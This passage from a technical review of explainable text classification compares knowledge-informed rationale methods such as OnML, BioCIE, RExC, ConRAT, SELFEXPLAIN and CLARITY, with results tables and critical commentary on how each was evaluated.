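| OLLIE | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| OnML | 25.5 | 33.5 |

OnML's lead over LIME is surprising because the tweet classifier is linear. Each word contributes separately to its output, apart from some rescaling, so the most damaging words to delete are those with the largest contributions, and knowing which words are related can't improve on that choice. LIME probably lost because it estimated the contributions imprecisely, while OnML ranks its explanations by a formula that already includes the effect of deleting them. OnML's explanations were therefore partly selected on the test used to score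 them. The formula for the change in score also includes OnML's own coefficients, so the fall in accuracy is the more reliable figure. On the complaints, OnML again had the largest change in score.

In the second test, crowd workers saw the explanations side by side, without the methods' names, and chose the best one. Four workers judged each of 300 tweets and five judged each of 300 complaints. OnML won the vote on both datasets. On complaints, a version of OnML without OLLIE's triples also beat LIME and OLLIE.

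This is the closest thing to direct evidence that an ontology improves highlights, but when the workers preferred OnML to LIME, they were comparing phrases with separate words. For one tweet, LIME highlighted "weed" and "smoking", and OnML produced "i smoking weed", which has the same two informative words. For one complaint, the version without triples produced "fha loan" (the FHA insures mortgages in the United States), and Lai and colleagues found that this gave no sense of why the consumer was complaining. The full version produced a clause about the FHA not reviewing loans. Some of the readability therefore seems to come from the extracted phrases, but they were not enough on their own. For the complaints, Lai and colleagues also added the phrases from the word search to OLLIE's triples, without ontology links. This combination lost to OnML, though that may be partly because OLLIE's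 explanations were wordier.

OnML never changes the classifier, so the ontology affects only what the reader sees.

### Medical concepts in BioCIE

A knowledge base can also help by linking different words for the same thing. BioCIE, a method from *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020), uses the UMLS, which combines more than 100 medical vocabularies. A program called MetaMap turns each text into a list of UMLS concepts. For a sentence about chemotherapy for "brain metastases from nsclc", the list includes "Metastatic malignant neoplasm to brain" and "Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma". A text that spells out the name of the cancer therefore shares a concept with one that uses the abbreviation.

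BioCIE then collects the labels that a classifier gave to many texts and looks for concepts that go with each label. It measures the association as

confidence(set, label) = P(set | label) / P(set)

where a set contains one or more concepts. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 texts "treatment for disease", and a concept occurs in 20 texts, 18 of them with this label. The formula gives 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. The confidence values that Moradi and Samwald report in their examples never exceed 1, so they probably used the share of texts containing the set that received the label, which is 18/20 = 0.90 here.

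A set qualifies if its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, and every smaller set within it qualifies too. In one text, BioCIE found "Combination Chemotherapy" with a confidence of 1.0, "Small cell carcinoma of lung" with 0.96, and the two together with 1.0. Because every smaller set must qualify, BioCIE can't discover a combination like "not good", in which neither word alone points to a negative label.

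To test an explanation, BioCIE adds up the confidences for each label and picks the label with the highest total. The total for "treatment for disease" in this text is 2.96. Fidelity is the percentage of texts on which the picked label matches the classifier's prediction. The table shows fidelity for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text.

| Method | Disease and treatment | Protein interactions | Hereditary diseases |
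|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 48.2 | 49.5 | 44.1 |
| MUSE (rules based on frequent words) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| LIME | 84.9 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| BioCIE | 91.7 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Across these datasets and two other classifiers, BioCIE scored between 88.9% and 93.1% and LIME between 79.3% and 85.5%. The hereditary disease dataset has just over 550 articles, and only a tenth were used for testing, so BioCIE's lead there in the table is about three articles.

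BioCIE also needed fewer units than LIME to reach 80% fidelity. It used 4 per text on average, compared with 5.5, and 22 per label, compared with 35. Moradi and Samwald treat shorter explanations as more interpretable. However, a unit is a set of concepts for BioCIE and a single word for LIME, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

High fidelity doesn't show that the classifier used the concepts, because BioCIE never alters a text to see how the classifier responds. This avoids the strange fragments that LIME relies on, but it can only establish a correlation between the concepts and the classifier's predictions. If texts that mention combination chemotherapy usually also contain the word "treatment", the classifier may have responded to "treatment" instead.

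Rare concepts are also a problem because the method sets no minimum frequency. A drug that occurs in a single text has a confidence of 1.0 for whatever label the classifier gave that text. One of the examples, "Roxithromycin 150 MG", has a confidence of 1.0. If BioCIE's concept sets came from the same texts used to measure fidelity, as the description suggests, such concepts would raise its fidelity score without explaining anything.

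The UMLS also contains relations between concepts, but BioCIE doesn't use them to build its sets. It groups "Combination Chemotherapy" with "Small cell carcinoma of lung", and "Roxithromycin 150 MG" with "Placebos", because the concepts in each pair are associated with the same label. BioCIE uses the knowledge base to standardise the vocabulary and statistics to group the concepts. Like OnML, it doesn't change the classifier.

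### Word lists as training labels

External knowledge can change what a classifier relies on only if it is used in training. The simplest form of such knowledge is a list of important words. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses such lists to mark words automatically and trains classifiers to rely on the marked words. For sentiment, the list contains words with extreme ratings. For event detection, it contains every word that annotators marked at least once in the training set as reporting an event.

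A list can't take context into account. One film review begins "Painful to watch, but viewers willing to take a chance will be rewarded", and later praises "accomplished and riveting" performances. The sentiment list marks "painful" and "riveting" as equally important. Experts gave "riveting" a weight of 0.9 and "painful" only 0.1, and they also marked "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished", which the list misses.

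Earlier methods of this kind asked the classifier to spread its reliance evenly over the marked words. With k marked words, the penalty is

sum over marked words of (s(i) − 1/k)²

where s(i) is word i's share of the total gradient. Suppose "painful" has a share of 0.1, "riveting" 0.4 and "but" 0.2. The penalty is (0.1 − 0.5)² + (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.17, and it reaches zero only when "painful" and "riveting" have half each and "but" has nothing.

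Huang and colleagues propose two changes. The "order" penalty only requires each marked word to have a higher share than every unmarked one:

sum over marked words of min(s(i) / largest unmarked share − 1, 0)²

"Riveting" now adds nothing, and "painful" adds (0.1/0.2 − 1)² = 0.25. If the share of "painful" rose to just above 0.2, the penalty would be zero, and "but" could keep its share of 0.2. The "gate" applies the penalty at random, less often as the marked words' total share grows, so it usually doesn't penalize a sentence in which one marked word already dominates. When the total is 0.5, it applies the penalty half the time.

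The table shows average F1 over five runs of a convolutional network.

| Training | Film-review sentences | Event triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Even reliance on marked words | 85.4 | 70.5 |
| Gate | 85.4 | 71.4 |
| Order | 86.2 | 71.5 |
| Gate and order | 86.2 | 72.6 |

The gate doesn't improve results on film reviews, probably because they average fewer than one marked word per sentence, compared with 4.7 in the event data. When Huang and colleagues removed 30% of the marks from the event data, the performance of the order penalty dropped only slightly, while that of even reliance fell almost to the level of training without marks.

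Here the knowledge probably did change what the classifier used, since it made better predictions on unseen texts. The gradient shares also moved as intended, but this is weaker evidence because training targeted them, as CREX's training targets deletion scores. A word list doesn't specify which words belong together, so it can only affect semantic coherence indirectly, by favouring words of one type. The experiments measured classification rather than the quality of highlights.

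### Asking for facts about the selected words

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, describe RExC, in which the highlight determines what knowledge the model receives. It works in five steps:

1. A HardKuma selector picks words from the input.
2. Each selected word or phrase goes to COMET, a language model trained to produce common-sense facts. COMET's own parameters stay fixed.
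3. A second HardKuma selector keeps a few of the returned facts.
4. A language model writes an explanation based on these facts and the input.
5. A classifier predicts the label from the internal representation of the explanation, together with a representation of the input.

In one example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. RExC selects "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes", and the second selector keeps the facts that men are people and that a bicycle race requires bikes. These facts show why the selected words belong together, which readers would have to infer from a highlight alone.

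The training loss has no term for how related the selected words are. It penalises the number of selected words, the switches between selected and unselected words, and the number of selected facts. It rewards correct labels and written explanations that resemble human ones. Related words have an advantage only if the facts they retrieve help with these goals.

Majumder and colleagues removed parts of the system and had people rate 250 written explanations per version, all for correct predictions. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, with "yes" scored as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The table lists label accuracy, then average rating, both in percent. In ComVE, the task is to pick the sentence that defies common sense.

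| Version | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RExC | 92.9 / 94.9 | 83.6 / 87.4 | 97.2 / 87.3 |
| No selection of facts | 92.8 / 92.8 | 83.2 / 85.0 | 97.1 / 84.4 |
| No selection of words | 92.3 / 83.4 | 81.4 / 66.7 | 96.5 / 67.2 |
| No knowledge and no selection of words | 92.2 / 82.9 | 80.8 / 65.9 | 96.0 / 66.6 |
| Facts looked up in ConceptNet | 92.7 / 87.6 | 82.2 / 79.3 | 96.4 / 62.2 |
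| Human-written explanations | – / 98.1 | – / 84.8 | – / 91.6 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the word selector. Compared with using no knowledge, ratings were less than one point higher with COMET alone and 12 to 22 points higher with COMET and the selector. Selecting words therefore seems to make the knowledge useful, probably because facts about every word in a text are mostly irrelevant.

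The table doesn't show the reverse, that knowledge improves the selected words. RExC's words agreed with human highlights better than those of earlier models, with a token-level F1 of 73.5 against 70.2 on e-SNLI and 56.1 against 51.9 on CoS-E. But RExC also used a large pretrained network and learned from human-written explanations. Removing the selection of facts lowered these scores by only 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't include a version that selected words but received no facts, which would have shown whether the facts helped.

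ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, helped less than COMET. It returned nothing for 23% of e-SNLI examples, and on ComVE, explanations based on it got lower ratings than explanations written without external knowledge. COMET always returns something, but its facts can be made up.

Unlike the ontology in OnML, the facts in RExC enter the model's prediction, but how much they matter is less clear. Majumder and colleagues report that accuracy on e-SNLI fell by 49 points when they retrained the model without the selected facts, compared with 14 for randomly chosen facts. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the version that has neither facts nor word selection, which is only 0.7 points below the full model's. The final classifier also receives a representation of the whole input, so it has evidence beyond the selected words and facts.

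### Automatic scores and human ratings

Another experiment with COMET found much less benefit. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) added knowledge to a recurrent model that labels sentence pairs from e-SNLI and writes an explanation. One version received COMET facts about the noun and verb phrases in both sentences. Another used ConceptNet's word vectors to direct attention towards related words, such as "playground" and "playroom". They also tested larger language models, which acquire knowledge from their training text.

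| Model | Label accuracy (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.2 | 19.7 |
| With COMET facts | 89.0 | 18.8 |
| With ConceptNet attention | 89.0 | 20.1 |
| With both | 89.1 | 19.7 |
| GPT-2 | 89.7 | 26.9 |
| Filtered ensemble | 90.2 | 27.1 |
| WT5-11B | 92.3 | 29.0 |

The filtered ensemble combines the labels of the smaller models and GPT-2 and leaves out any model whose explanation doesn't fit its label. WT5-11B is a language model with 11 billion parameters.

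The knowledge bases hardly affected the scores, while the language models raised BLEU considerably. Schuff and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate explanations for 100 sentence pairs, half of which required a lot of outside knowledge. The workers judged whether the label and the explanation were correct, and whether the explanation was grammatical and included the necessary common sense. Each model received 500 ratings per question.

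People's ratings didn't follow the automatic scores. The only statistically significant differences between models were in the correctness of explanations, where the filtered ensemble was rated higher than the base model and the model with both kinds of external knowledge. WT5-11B, which had the best automatic scores, wasn't rated significantly differently from any other model. No two models differed significantly on the inclusion of common sense, which the external knowledge was supposed to improve.

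A lack of significant differences doesn't prove the explanations were equally good. The human-written explanations were in the lower half of the ratings on all four questions, so either they were poor or the workers couldn't tell good ones from bad. Schuff and colleagues suspect that e-SNLI is no longer suitable for comparing strong models.

The results fit those of RExC better than they appear to. The model with COMET facts queried COMET for every noun and verb phrase without selecting the important ones first, and RExC also gained almost nothing from COMET without its word selector. However, both studies asked people about written explanations rather than highlighted words. Someone may like the sentence "music can alleviate boredom" without finding the highlighted words "boredom" and "music" any more coherent.

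### Coherence without a knowledge base

Some methods aim for coherent highlights without an external knowledge base, for example by penalising selections to which a language model assigns low probability. This penalty would favour "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" over "ruby", "amber" and "color" taken from three different sentences. Because it rewards fluent text, it tends to miss related words that are far apart, much as the continuity penalty does.

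The model can also learn its own groups. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) describes ConRAT, which selects several fixed-length spans from each text instead of a single highlight. Each span represents a "concept", such as a beer's smell or taste. ConRAT detects which concepts the text mentions, and its predictor adds up their contributions to the label.

Two penalties keep the concepts distinct. The overlap penalty grows with the square of the number of words that two spans share, so two spans with three words in common add 2 × 3² = 18 before weighting. The diversity penalty is the average similarity between the vectors that represent the spans. Neither penalty requires the words within a span to be related, so the method relies on neighbouring words usually being related.

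Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews using only the overall rating. It learned ten concepts, and they kept the five that overlapped least and matched these by hand to the five aspects of the reviews. With 20-word spans, ConRAT's average F1 against human highlights was 44.9, compared with 34.8 for INVRAT, which they trained separately on each aspect's ratings. With 10-word spans, the scores were closer, at 28.0 and 25.5. Matching by hand helped ConRAT somewhat. The 20-word selection also isn't very sparse, since five spans can cover 100 words of an average 184-word review.

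People shown a single span also correctly guessed both its aspect and whether the opinion was positive more often with ConRAT than with any of the four other methods. The penalties contributed to this separation. In a version with five concepts and 10-word spans, F1 fell from 26.9 to 18.4 without the overlap penalty and to 17.0 without the diversity penalty, while label accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to about 91%.

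ConRAT's predictor receives only the selected spans, so the grouping affects both the evidence it predicts from and how that evidence is presented. But the choice of spans could itself reveal the label, as in other select-then-predict models.

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses a grammatical parser to divide each sentence into phrases, then scores each phrase's relevance to the label. It also retrieves similar phrases from the training texts. For a restaurant review, it might highlight "the good soup" and retrieve "great food" and "excellent taste". These phrases are semantically related, although the model was not given the information that soup is a food.

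With the additional layers, RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 94.8% to 95.1%. The model still predicts the label from a representation of the whole text, so the phrases are explanations produced alongside the prediction. Human judges reportedly found these explanations more understandable and trustworthy than the output of standard methods.

Rajagopal and colleagues also used the FRESH procedure to train a new classifier on the explanations alone. It was right 84% of the time with the highlighted phrases, compared with 81% with words chosen by attention and 90% with full texts. With the phrases retrieved from other texts, it did better than with the full text. This last result calls for caution. The model retrieves those phrases using a representation trained to predict the label, so they probably convey its own prediction. "Great food" may then appear because the model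 has already classified the review as positive.

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, CLARITY. It selects a short span, converts it into a list of concept values between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from those values. The training loss rewards continuous spans, few active concepts and concepts that differ from one another. CLARITY was most accurate on DBpedia, a collection of texts sorted by topic, and Bailleux and colleagues suggest that topics correspond to concepts more neatly than sentiments do.

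CLARITY lets users set a single concept to 0 or 1 and measure how the label's probability changes, which a list of highlighted words doesn't allow. If setting a concept to 0 lowers the probability of "sports" from 0.9 to 0.4, the classifier depended on that concept. An optional connection can let information from the text bypass the concepts, so the test requires switching it off or holding it fixed.

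The test doesn't show which words the concept depends on. CLARITY applies its mask to contextual token vectors, so unselected words can still influence the concept. Its concepts also have no definitions from outside the model, so someone has to look at the spans that activate a concept and decide what they have in common, whereas an ontology would at least supply a name.
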